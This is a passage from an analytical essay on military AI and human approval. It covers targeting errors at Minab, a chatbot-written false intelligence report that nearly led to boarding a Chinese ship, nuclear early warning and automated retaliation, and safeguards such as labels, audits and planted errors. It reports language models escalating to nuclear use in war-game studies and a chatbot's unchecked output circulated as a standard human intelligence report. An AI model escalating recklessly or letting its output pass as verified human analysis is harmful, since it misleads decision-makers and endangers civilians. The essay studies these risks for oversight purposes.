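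It is also unclear whether anyone carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. If staff did vet the school, the check failed, and that problem needs a quite different fix than if commanders chose not to use the check.

Outdated data led to deadly targeting errors long before AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government said that its targeters had used outdated maps and that its databases had the embassy at an old address, but China never accepted this explanation. An intelligence officer had tried to raise doubts about the target before the attack. The case strongly resembles Minab and supports Marijan's conclusion in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*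 that outdated intelligence, rather than AI itself, was the likely cause at Minab. AI may still have contributed by making a first day with 1,000 targets possible, which left less time for each one.

Palantir has since changed Maven. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the software can now recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify the target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

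The new feature might have caught the mistake if it could read the analyst's 2019 note or compare the entry with a public map. If it could read only the target database, it would have found the same wrong classification as everyone else. Commanders also have to act on what it flags. If it flags 200 targets out of 1,000 and an analyst needs two hours to resolve each, the work takes 400 hours, or 50 analysts for an eight-hour shift. A headquarters without 50 spare analysts will be tempted to bypass the flags again.

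The Pentagon had not published its findings by mid-October 2026, although officials said the investigation had been all but complete for months. Officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. The detailed accounts of what went wrong inside Centcom therefore come mainly from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reasons to blame or protect the software.

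The report could usefully explain what happened to the analyst's warning. In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards. The 2019 analyst exercised judgment, but it made no difference because no one with authority over the target list had to read the warning.

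### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that, according to an American intelligence report, was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely and found it was wrong. CNN revealed the episode in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The account relies on anonymous sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" and thought it had almost started a war.

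Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) relays CNN's account of how the error spread. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then circulated it.

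Military decision-makers are used to trusting that format. It normally suggests that a trained person has weighed the sources, so a reader can reasonably give the contents more credit than a chatbot's note. Here the AI reproduced the format without the work that usually goes into it, and the officers who planned the boarding may not have known they were relying on a machine.

Keating calls the analyst's report a textbook example of automation bias. That is probably right about the analyst, though nobody has said how much the analyst checked. The term doesn't describe the officers who acted on the report, at least not in any sense that training would correct, because they thought a colleague had produced it. Teaching them to be sceptical of AI would have had no effect unless somebody told them that AI was involved.

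Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to question where their data came from or to pass on their uncertainty, but that AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the source. There may also be no common standard for catching such mistakes. Intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different rules, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

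Human approval worked in this case, because somebody asked for a second look and it stopped the operation. But the second look came very late, and CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying or what had prompted the closer look. One plausible reason is that boarding a Chinese ship is an extraordinary act, so people ask what the evidence is. A storage shed on a list of 1,000 targets doesn't prompt that question. If this is right, the same chatbot error would have been more likely to get through in a routine nomination, and the public would probably never have heard about it.

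### Minutes per target

The time a person can spend on each nomination depends on the number of targets and reviewers, both of which commanders control. If *N* targets a day each need *t* minutes of review, a force needs *Nt*/1,440 reviewers on duty at all times, since a day has 1,440 minutes. The table assumes that reviewers do nothing else.

| Review time per target | Reviewers on duty for 1,000 targets a day | Targets one round-the-clock post can pass in a day |
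| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | Fewer than 1 | 4,320 |
| 2 minutes | 1.4 | 720 |
| 20 minutes | 13.9 | 72 |
| 2 hours | 83.3 | 12 |

Reviewing 1,000 targets a day at 20 minutes each requires 14 people on duty at all times, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them all in about five and a half hours.

Forty-two reviewers could give 1,000 targets 20 minutes each in one eight-hour shift, and 42 is not many for a force that can strike that many targets in a day. The planners of the Iran campaign had several days, even after the collapse of negotiations shortened their schedule. Over five days, nine reviewers on eight-hour shifts could have given every target 20 minutes. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, distinguished in comments to Bloomberg between a rush to hit pre-planned targets and decisions in active combat, particularly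 when a country starts the operation by choice.

If all 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps's Maven example had split 1,000 targets among themselves over an eight-hour shift, each target would have received 9.6 minutes of staff time. With a staff of 2,000, each would have received 16 hours. Most of those 2,000 people were not checking targets, and many were doing work that a computer does better. But some would have handled the images and files and had a chance to notice something odd.

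Software could also give people more time to think. If Maven does the searching, analysts can spend the hours they save on checking targets. But the commander decides how to use that time, and under pressure may prefer more targets. The lawyers Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), cite a Centcom claim that it was generating 1,000 targets an hour. This figure counts targets generated rather than struck. Centcom would have needed 333 reviewers on duty at once to give each target 20 minutes.

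Dorsey and Moffett also mention reports of about 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran, and doubt that AI is making war more precise. The death toll alone can't show whether they are right, because we don't know how many civilians would have died in the same campaign without AI. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. More strikes or looser rules could also explain the increase, but the finding does place some burden of proof on people who claim that faster targeting is also more careful.

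More time to review the target file would not necessarily have saved the school, because the file classified it wrongly. A reviewer who spent five minutes with a recent satellite image might have caught the error. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target entries with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. That seems a better use of AI than producing more target nominations for the same few people to approve.

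### Options that never reach the commander

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can only review what is on the screen. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a workflow, which it calls by that name, in which software determines the options before a commander starts to weigh them. The commander approves or rejects what is left without seeing what the system filtered out. Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer who supports Special Operations Command, published the article the month before the war with Iran began.

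Suppose intelligence suggests that an enemy headquarters is in one of three buildings, and the software estimates the chances at 36%, 33% and 31%. A commander who sees all three estimates can tell that the evidence barely favours any building, and will probably wait. But if the software shows only the "best match", an officer could examine that building for an hour, find nothing that rules it out, and approve an attack that is more likely than not to hit the wrong place.

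Talbert argues that this isn't automation bias, which he describes as giving too much weight to one visible option among several. The distinction is useful, but he draws it too sharply. A commander who could have opened the full list but didn't bother has made an omission error, which is a form of automation bias, and training might help. But if the commander has no access to the full list, scepticism won't recover it. Talbert's remedy suits that second situation. He thinks doctrine should require systems to show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or uncertainty, even when this takes longer, except in missile defence.

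Staffs have always filtered options for their commanders, because nobody could read everything. A general who receives three plans can ask the junior officers which others they rejected and why. When software does the filtering, however, the answer depends on whether the designers kept a record of the rejected options and whether anyone nearby understands how the ranking works.

Talbert describes an exercise in which he played for the enemy side, whose AI system was searching hotel surveillance feeds for a member of the other team. The man lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system ranked that feed below others with more confident matches. When another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the software only because the low-ranked footage had been kept and there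 was a separate reason to check it.

The missing item in Minab was the analyst's 2019 note, and no AI is known to have filtered it out. It was left out years before the war because two databases were not connected, and Maven's users then worked quickly with the information that remained. The ship case may be closer to what Talbert fears, if the chatbot discarded other readings of the cargo manifest and gave the analyst only one.

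When software recommends targets, the option commanders most easily overlook is attacking nothing. Talbert warns that AI recommendations can lead to strikes a commander might otherwise skip, and Shereshevsky makes a similar argument about the erosion of restraint. The experiments with soldiers and cadets can't measure this effect, because the researchers chose the cases and showed them to every participant. An exercise could measure it by giving one staff the software's ranked list and another the unranked intelligence, then comparing which targets each staff proposed and how often each proposed none.

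## Would fewer humans make nuclear warning and retaliation safer?

A nuclear launch involves three decisions, usually made by different people. Officers at a warning centre decide whether to believe that missiles are coming, a national leader decides whether to order a launch, and crews decide whether to carry it out. Hesitation is useful at the warning centre, where waiting a few minutes can give officers time to get better evidence, and in the leader's office, since nobody can call back a ballistic missile. Armed forces try to train crews not to hesitate, because an enemy who expected them to refuse might be more tempted to attack. Automating one of these decisions might therefore be sensible even if automating the others would be reckless.

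### The crews who turn the keys

The US Air Force keeps two officers on duty in each of the underground centres that control its Minuteman missiles. A reliability programme screens them for problems such as drug abuse and mental illness, and keeps monitoring those it accepts. Former officers say the Air Force also asks trainees whether they would be willing to launch, and reassigns those who wouldn't. The rest rehearse launches in simulators until the procedure is routine.

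A launch order arrives as a coded message. Two officers decode it and compare it with codes from a safe that neither can open alone. If the codes match, they unlock the missiles and turn their keys together, using controls too far apart for one person to reach. These precautions guard against forged orders and rogue officers. A matching code confirms only that someone authorized sent the order, not that the enemy attack is real or that the order is lawful or wise.

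One crew's refusal would do little to stop a launch. Five crews share control of a squadron of 50 missiles, and launch commands from any two are enough to fire them. Stopping the launch would therefore take at least four refusals. If each crew independently had a 20% chance of refusing, that would happen only 0.7% of the time. Even if each had a 50% chance, the launch would go ahead 81% of the time. And unlike the volunteers in Milgram's experiments who saw their peers refuse, a crew underground can't see whether anyone else is refusing.

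In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, was training for a missile crew when he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force took him out of training and told him he had no need to know. A board of officers later recommended his discharge for failing to show acceptable leadership.

The Air Force had a point, because an officer with no evidence about the attack or the president's state of mind would stop good orders as readily as bad ones. A launch centre is therefore a poor place to check orders. But there is no dependable check higher up either, because an American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said he would tell a president if an order was illegal and would propose lawful options. That could work in a slow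 crisis, but a president who believed missiles were 15 minutes away would have little time for advice.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. A training tape was feeding a simulated attack into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without the president aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack and established within about six minutes that there wasn't one.

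On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, different command posts had different totals, and NORAD's sensors had detected nothing. A faulty 46-cent chip was putting 2s into routine test messages where the missile count should have been zero. The chip set off another alarm three days later.

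On 26 September 1983, the new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system had flaws, and staff who checked the satellite images by eye saw no launch. Ground radars also found nothing, but only after he had made his first judgment. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

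The American officers had an easier problem than Petrov because their sensors were working. The errors arose between the sensors and the screens, so the officers could check the original data. Petrov's sensors were wrong, and he had to rely partly on his belief that an American attack would begin with many missiles. That belief was reasonable but risky, because an attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership could have begun with only a few.

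Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that Petrov decided not to report the warning up the chain of command, as does Keating. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that Petrov reported a malfunction. Petrov's own interviews support this second version, in which he telephoned his superiors and told them the alarm was false.

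It is also unclear whether Petrov prevented a war, though he certainly prevented a dangerous alert. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have launched on information from a single system, and Soviet leaders might well have waited for radar confirmation. But a confident report of five missiles would have reached them during an autumn when they feared an American attack.

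### The trouble with remembered successes

These stories are weak evidence that people reliably catch false alarms. Officers who failed to stop 60% of serious false alarms would still stop three in a row about 6% of the time. More fundamentally, if one of the alarms had led to a nuclear war, few people would be left to study it, so the record was always going to consist of successes.

A larger sample of alarms adds only a little evidence. In 1980, a US Senate report counted about 150 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough to need evaluation, and only four of them led to a higher state of alert. This shows that officers were used to dismissing false alarms, though most were probably easy to recognise. But nobody has ever had to recognise a real nuclear missile attack, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would also have been right every time.

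How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. In a severe crisis, when the chance might be one in 1,000 per day, about half of the alarms will be real. Scepticism that is justified in a quiet year could therefore be a mistake during a war.

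A second, independent sensor would help a great deal. If it is as reliable as the first and their false alarms are unrelated, an alarm from both in the severe crisis is 99.9% likely to be real. An alarm from only one must be false, since neither ever misses an attack. Real sensors are less reliable and share some weaknesses, but the calculation shows why the officers of 1979 and 1980 were right to look for separate evidence.

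AI could supply such evidence. Horowitz points out that faster recognition of a launch could give leaders more time to think. But developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from, and an enemy might hack or deceive it. He also worries that confidence in the software could lead armed forces to employ fewer watch officers, or a future officer in Petrov's position to accept its output. He suggests that a little too much distrust might be a useful precaution here. The software would also have to report separately from the other sensors, or officers would all rely on a single label again, as in the air-defence example.

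### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

The strongest argument for automating retaliation is that it could reduce the pressure on leaders to act quickly. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack, with nobody left to order a response, has a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives. If retaliation will follow regardless, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is false.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a system along these lines called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, once somebody had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it gave launch authority to a junior official in a protected bunker. It could then fire rockets that would broadcast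 the launch order to the surviving forces.

The Soviet Perimeter system automated part of the decision to order a launch but kept at least one person in the process. It also required actual explosions, so the alarm that Petrov faced wouldn't have triggered it. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, argued that it protected against a hasty launch by leaders who had received a false warning.

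Its effect on that danger is impossible to measure, because nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have behaved without it. It also introduced a new danger, because a nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb, combined with a communications failure, could have looked like the destruction of the Soviet government. The official in the bunker would then have had launch authority, very little information and a strong reason to believe that everyone above him was dead.

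Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States may need its own automated system, based on AI, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles may leave it too little time to respond. Such a system could reassure a president as Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders. But if it launched on warning of an attack, rather than after explosions, it would remove the extra time that makes Perimeter defensible.

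### Threats that nobody can call off

Automation might also help a state get its way without fighting. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) compares this to giving a computer the power to launch, since a computer won't back down out of fear unless somebody programs it to.

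They tested the idea on the British public and on 117 Members of Parliament (MPs). Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO countries, including Britain, if NATO responded with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, the Russian president kept control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system would launch them automatically if Russia's sensors detected the NATO response.

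In a sample of 800 members of the public, automation raised the perceived chance that Russia would carry out its threat by about 12 percentage points. The share who strongly opposed defying Russia was 20% with automation and 10.9% without it. In a second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public and milder wording, automation again made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

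The MPs, by contrast, put the chance of Russia carrying out its threat at about 39% in both versions, yet were nine points less likely to support defying it when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine they couldn't bargain with, or may have found it easier to justify backing down. The second explanation may hold because, as Johnson (2023) argues in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, retreating from a machine is less of a test of wills and so damages a leader's reputation less.

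The effect would probably be smaller in a real crisis. The experimenters told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real adversary would find this very hard to verify, and the state making the threat would have good reason to bluff. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can be frightening without being certain, but they call the effects modest and advise NATO countries against automating their own launches.

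A more believable threat can still make nuclear war more likely. Suppose a target defies a human-controlled threat 50% of the time, and the leader carries it out in 10% of those cases. The threat then leads to nuclear use 5% of the time. If automation cuts defiance to 41%, but the machine always launches when the target defies the threat, it leads to nuclear use 41% of the time.

Automation reduces the risk only if *a* + (1 − *a*)*e* < *hf*, where *h* and *a* are the chances of defiance under human and automated control, *f* is the chance that a leader goes through with the threat, and *e* is the chance that the machine launches by mistake when nobody has defied it. In the example, the chance of defiance would have to fall below 5% even if the machine never made a mistake. A leader who is losing a war might accept the gamble anyway, which is why the experimental results are worrying.

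A system that launches when it detects strike aircraft might also make a serious mistake, such as reading an exercise, a sensor fault or a third country's deception as an attack. Johnson stresses that if nobody can stop the device after switching it on, no person decides whether to escalate. Adding a way to cancel the launch would reduce that danger, but it would also weaken deterrence, because an adversary who knew about it would have less reason to believe the threat.

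### Who would be tempted to automate?

Horowitz argues that a state's temptation to automate nuclear launch depends mainly on whether it thinks it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. A state that is confident of this gains little from automation and takes on a new risk of accidents, while one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes has more to gain. He says North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted. He also thinks autocrats may prefer machines because they don't trust their officers to obey.

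This fits the Soviet fear of losing the leadership, but Perimeter suggests that a vulnerable command can matter more than vulnerable weapons. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads, many on submarines and mobile launchers, and could be fairly sure that some would survive. It was less sure that anyone would survive to order their use. Protecting communications and the line of succession might therefore reduce the temptation to automate retaliation more than building extra missiles would.

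AI could also increase the temptation indirectly. If drones and underwater sensors made mobile launchers and submarines easier to track, countries that rely on these weapons might become less confident that they would survive a first strike. Horowitz doubts that the technology will make such an attack practical soon, because launchers move and the sea is hard to monitor. But a government that feared an attack might react before one became practical.

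### Language models in war games

Even if leaders keep control of the weapons, software may influence what they believe and which options they consider. Researchers have therefore put language models in charge of governments in simulated crises.

In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, each of five language models played all eight nations in an invented world for 14 turns. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario affected their choices. Developers have since replaced all these models several times.

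In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 longer games between newer models, each playing the leader of a fictional nuclear power. Every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model played a leader 14 times. The table shows how often each model reached each level of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
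| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini started the only deliberate all-out war. In GPT-5.2's two cases, the model chose a lower level of escalation and a random "accident" built into the game raised it. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change, but the result suggests that testing a model in one kind of crisis can poorly predict its behavior in another.

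*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports less alarming results. The researchers asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, half of them about escalation. They varied the country and wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, but they chose nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

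Part of the difference from Payne's results arises because Payne counted games rather than answers. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time on each turn, independently, would do so at least once in about 28% of such games, still far below the 64% to 86% in the table. Facing an opponent over many turns, in a game that somebody has to win, probably made the models more aggressive.

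The answers in the benchmark also changed from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked only once could be misled about what the model usually recommends, and one who wanted a particular answer could keep asking until the model gave it. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

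The models' advice also varied by country. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and the right advice may differ between them.

None of this shows how likely a real nuclear war is. Nobody dies in a simulation, and the models may have responded to it as a game. People also respond to simulations this way. Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues ran war games with officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups that could hack their opponent's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack, though no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models were more reckless than the people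 they might advise.

The studies of models also leave out the person who receives the advice. A president might ignore a model's advice to threaten a nuclear strike, or might see the threat as a reasonable middle option because it appears between a conventional attack and a nuclear one. Researchers could test this by giving experienced officials the same crisis with sound advice, bad advice or no advice, and recording what they would order.

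### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that, as far as anyone knew, Donald Trump had not rescinded the understanding. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have made some form of this commitment.

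American policy goes further than the joint statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, which would cover warning as well as launch. In its defence act for 2025, Congress also called for a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that bringing AI into nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

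The 2024 statement was fairly easy to make, since few leaders want to give up control of their most powerful weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls it "low-hanging fruit" for this reason. It is still useful because a state would have to break a public promise before making an automated threat. But it isn't legally binding, and other countries would struggle to check whether a launch system was automatic.

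It also covers only the order to launch. A leader who kept control of that order could still believe a false AI-written report that an attack was coming and start a war by mistake. In a similar case, a false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes a binding agreement on human control, along with automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation. It also recommends that nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Nobel laureates quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* call for longer decision times and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. A second person could restrain a reckless president but might be misled by the same false warning. Longer decision times would let both people wait for radar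 data.

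## Can procedure, training and law keep human approval real?

Most proposals for making human approval more than a formality involve one or more of seven measures. Officers would judge a case before seeing the machine's answer, and a second check would use different data. Machine-written text would stay labelled as such as it moved up the chain of command. Crews would practise on machine failures, people would have to explain how they checked, and juniors could stop an attack without penalty. Software would log the time spent on each review and every override. Armed forces have published little evidence on any of these measures, so most of the evidence comes from civilians doing other work.

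### Independent judgments

An officer who has to record a judgment before the software shows its answer must look at the evidence first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea and two similar ones on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the answer or ask for it. The second group followed wrong advice less often than the first, but still followed it sometimes. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so officers might resist them.

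The West Point experiment can't show how much it matters that people answer before seeing advice, because everyone in it did so. Recording a judgment first also helps only people who have information to base it on, and a commander who receives only the word "hostile" would be recording a guess.

The main drawback of requiring officers to form their own judgment is the time it takes. At five minutes each, 1,000 nominations would need about 83 hours of extra work. A headquarters could require this for a random tenth of nominations, which would show how well its officers judge by themselves but leave the other nine-tenths unprotected. Requiring it for every strike on a building where people might live would probably be a better use of the same hours.

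A second check adds little unless the reviewer knows where each piece of evidence came from and how old it is. Suppose that 1% of the military buildings in a target database switch to civilian use each year and nobody updates the entries. After seven years, about 68 of every 1,000 entries will be wrong. If fresh satellite images reveal four-fifths of the changes, about 14 wrong entries will remain, whereas a second officer who rereads the database will find none of the errors. Fresh images require satellite time and analysts, and an analyst who spots a change needs a way to get the building off the target list.

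Some targets lose their military status much more easily than others. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes that autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It contrasts these with a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A human reviewer could use the same distinction to spend more time on targets such as naval buildings, which can become schools, than on warships, which rarely change to civilian use.

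### Labels and explanations

Labeling claims written by software might have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship before anyone prepared to board. Each label would identify its claim as software-written, give the original source and name anyone who had verified it. The label would stay with the claim even after an analyst pasted it into a standard report. American intelligence agencies already require analysts to cite their sources in finished reports, so this would partly extend an existing practice.

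Indirect evidence suggests that officers would read such labels. The West Point cadets followed advice more often when they read that the adviser was well tested, even though its advice was no more accurate. A misleading label could therefore do harm. If software is soon used in nearly every report, a general "AI-assisted" label will become as easy to ignore as the word "Verify" was for Skitka's students. Marking the particular claims that nobody has checked would be more useful, because the reader can then do something about them.

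Explanations are a riskier remedy. An explanation helps an approver reject a wrong nomination only if it contains something that exposes the mistake. Otherwise it may make the nomination more persuasive. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. But in a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, people solving mazes with an AI's help followed fewer of its wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check.

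Suppose an approver reviews 100 nominations, of which 10 are wrong. Without explanations, the approver accepts 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 72 right and 4 wrong. With explanations, these rates rise to 90% and 60%, or 81 right and 6 wrong. The approver now trusts the software more both when it is right and when it is wrong, so only some of the extra trust is justified. Someone who counted only approvals would see a rise from 76 to 87 and consider it an improvement. The same doubt applies to the extra detail in the Israeli experiments.

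For the Minab school, software could have given the accurate explanation that the target database classified the building as part of a naval base, but this would not have helped the approver find the mistake. The date of the last image an analyst had examined would have been much more useful, as would a recent image beside an old one.

### Practice, accountability and the right to stop

Airports already train screeners on planted errors during their ordinary work. X-ray software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into an image of real luggage, then displays a message that the weapon was fictional. Screeners see far more weapons this way than passengers bring, and managers learn how many the screeners miss.

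People are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial images of luggage for particular objects. The searchers missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An officer whose software is nearly always right is also looking for something rare, and practice on failures makes errors more common in the officer's experience. Bahner and colleagues' experiment with a simulated plant supports this, since people who had seen the aid fail checked it more.

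Practice with planted errors takes time from other training and can make crews too suspicious, because people who expect more errors also tend to see errors that aren't there. If half of the alarms in an exercise are false, a missile-defence crew may learn to doubt a real one. Exercises therefore also need plenty of correct outputs, and enough variety in the planted errors that crews don't learn to recognise only those kinds.

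Making people answer for their decisions had mixed results in the flight simulators. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the wider research in 1999 and concluded that accountability makes people think harder only under certain conditions. People need to know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves, and to expect questions about how they decided rather than how things turned out. They also mustn't know what answer the audience wants, a condition that isn't met when an officer's commander has demanded 200 strikes by noon.

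Requiring a form for every nomination would probably produce the kind of empty certification that Wong and Gerras found in the US Army. A superior might do better to choose a few decisions at random each week and ask the officer, in person, which evidence he opened and what would have changed his mind. The commander should also have to explain how much time he allowed for each review, or the process will only serve to blame the officer.

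Letting juniors stop an attack has precedents in training. In American military flying exercises, any participant can call "knock it off", and everyone then stops the manoeuvre. Any soldier on a firing range can call a cease-fire. A similar rule in a targeting cell would let a sergeant hold a target nomination until somebody resolved a specific doubt. But stopping in training doesn't risk losing a battle, so these precedents don't show how often or how wisely people would use the power in war.

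The more people who can stop an attack, the more often correct attacks will be stopped by mistake. If ten people each wrongly stop 1% of correct attacks, independently of one another, together they will stop 9.6%. That may be acceptable if each stop delays a strike on a warehouse by an hour, but not if the target is an incoming missile. An air-defence crew could instead require juniors to voice doubts while leaving the decision with the officer in charge.

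It is also hard to guarantee that nobody suffers for using the power to stop an action. A commander who can't punish a sergeant for stopping a strike can still write a lukewarm performance report. A force could check for this by comparing the promotion rates of people who had stopped actions with those of similar colleagues who had not.

### An audit with planted errors

Logs of review times and overrides might have settled some of the disputes about Gaza and Minab. A log can show that an officer spent 20 seconds on a nomination, but a 20-minute entry may mean that he left the file open while he did something else. The number of overrides is also ambiguous. If 20 nominations in 1,000 are wrong and an officer rejects 20, he may have caught every error or rejected 20 good nominations. To tell which, the unit needs some nominations it already knows to be right or wrong.

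Suppose a unit plants 50 wrong nominations in an exercise, and its officers approve 4. The observed approval rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of 4 or more approvals, and if it were at the upper limit, there would be a 2.5% chance of 4 or fewer.

| Possible claim | Does the result support it? |
| --- | --- |
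| In exercises like this, our officers approve fewer than a fifth of such errors | Yes, but only just |
| They approve fewer than a tenth | No, the true rate could be nearly twice that |
| They do better than a unit that approved 8 out of 50 | No, chance could easily explain the difference |
| 8% of the strikes we approve are wrong | No, that depends on how often the software is wrong |
| They would notice a threat that the software missed | No, the audit tested only wrong nominations |

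If 100 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong, officers who approve 8% of the wrong ones let 8 wrong targets through. If only 10 are wrong, officers with the same error rate let through fewer than one on average. But Wolfe's result suggests that this rate would rise as errors became rarer, so a unit shouldn't assume that officers who approve 8% of planted errors will do as well with reliable software in a long war.

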